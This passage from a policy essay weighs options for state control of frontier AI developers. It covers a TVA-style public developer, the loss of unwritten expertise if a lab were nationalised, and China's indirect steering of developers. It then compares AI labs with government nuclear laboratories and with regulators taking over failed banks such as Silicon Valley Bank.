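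Congress could also build a public developer from scratch. Kim would model it on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that grew out of a dam and factories the government had begun during the First World War. Congress had turned down Henry Ford's bid for them. But a dam produces electricity for decades with routine maintenance, while a public AI developer would have to produce a new frontier model every few months to keep up.

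Most countries can't take over a leading developer, because the companies are American or Chinese. Italy's Five Star Movement has called for "state-run artificial intelligence" to protect public institutions from large technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) argues that the proposal confuses state ownership with technological sovereignty, since private Italian or European companies could also keep data under national control.

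Even a government that could afford to buy a developer might not keep what makes it valuable. Jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, argues that much of such a laboratory's value lies in knowledge its researchers have never written down. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers can leave for a rival at will, and many are rich enough not to need a job. Those who stay may work less hard. The government would then own a model that was falling behind, and the remaining staff might be unable to interpret the logs.

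The scenario is invented, and jhallard suggests it may become less realistic because developers are trying to automate their own research. The more they succeed, the fewer people the government would have to persuade to stay.

China's behaviour is some evidence that the worry about staff is justified. Beijing has far more power over private companies than Washington does, but the Cairo Review expects it to avoid outright seizure because this could drive away talent and slow research. Beijing can instead steer developers through licences, purchasing and access to computing power. A democracy could likewise require notice and access to evidence by law without owning the companies.

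### Nuclear laboratories and failed banks

The US government owns its nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and pays contractors to run them. Officials control the sites and records while the contractors recruit the scientists, but this arrangement does not guarantee that the scientists stay. In 2013 the director of Los Alamos halted most work at the laboratory's plutonium facility over safety problems, after many of its specialists in preventing accidental chain reactions had left.

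The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The government founded these laboratories and is the only customer for their weapons, so it never had to buy out investors or keep a commercial service running. It can also keep count of its plutonium, which a thief can't copy. And it has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the laboratories can do their job with old designs.

Secrecy is the more worrying part of the comparison. In December 1949 the government's plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, released radioactive iodine in a secret experiment, and people who lived downwind did not find out until 1986. If the government owned a frontier developer, it could be operator, injured party and investigator in the same incident, and it could classify the evidence. In 2026 the public learned a great deal from companies, outside researchers and courts that did not answer to the White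 House. Anthropic also refused to let the state use its model for mass surveillance, which a state-owned developer could not do. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer makes a broader case against state control and observes that people have called for it in every major technological revolution.

Regulators take control of a bank only when it fails, and they give up control soon afterwards. On Friday 10 March 2023, California closed Silicon Valley Bank and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took it over. Customers could withdraw their money on Monday, and another bank bought most of the business two weeks later. Large banks have to prepare for failure by writing "living wills", which set out how regulators could wind them down without a panic.

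A similar law for AI could let an official take temporary charge of a developer that had lost control of its models. The official could preserve the logs, keep safe services running and return the company to its owners once it was fit to operate. Developers would have to write a plan for this in advance and show that somebody else could carry it out.

But a failing bank mainly lacks money, which the government can supply over a weekend. The government can't repair a dangerous model that quickly, and if the researchers who could repair it resigned, the official in charge would be worse off. Bank customers can also move to any of several thousand other banks, because dollars are the same at each one, whereas the Department of War needed seven months to move to other models.
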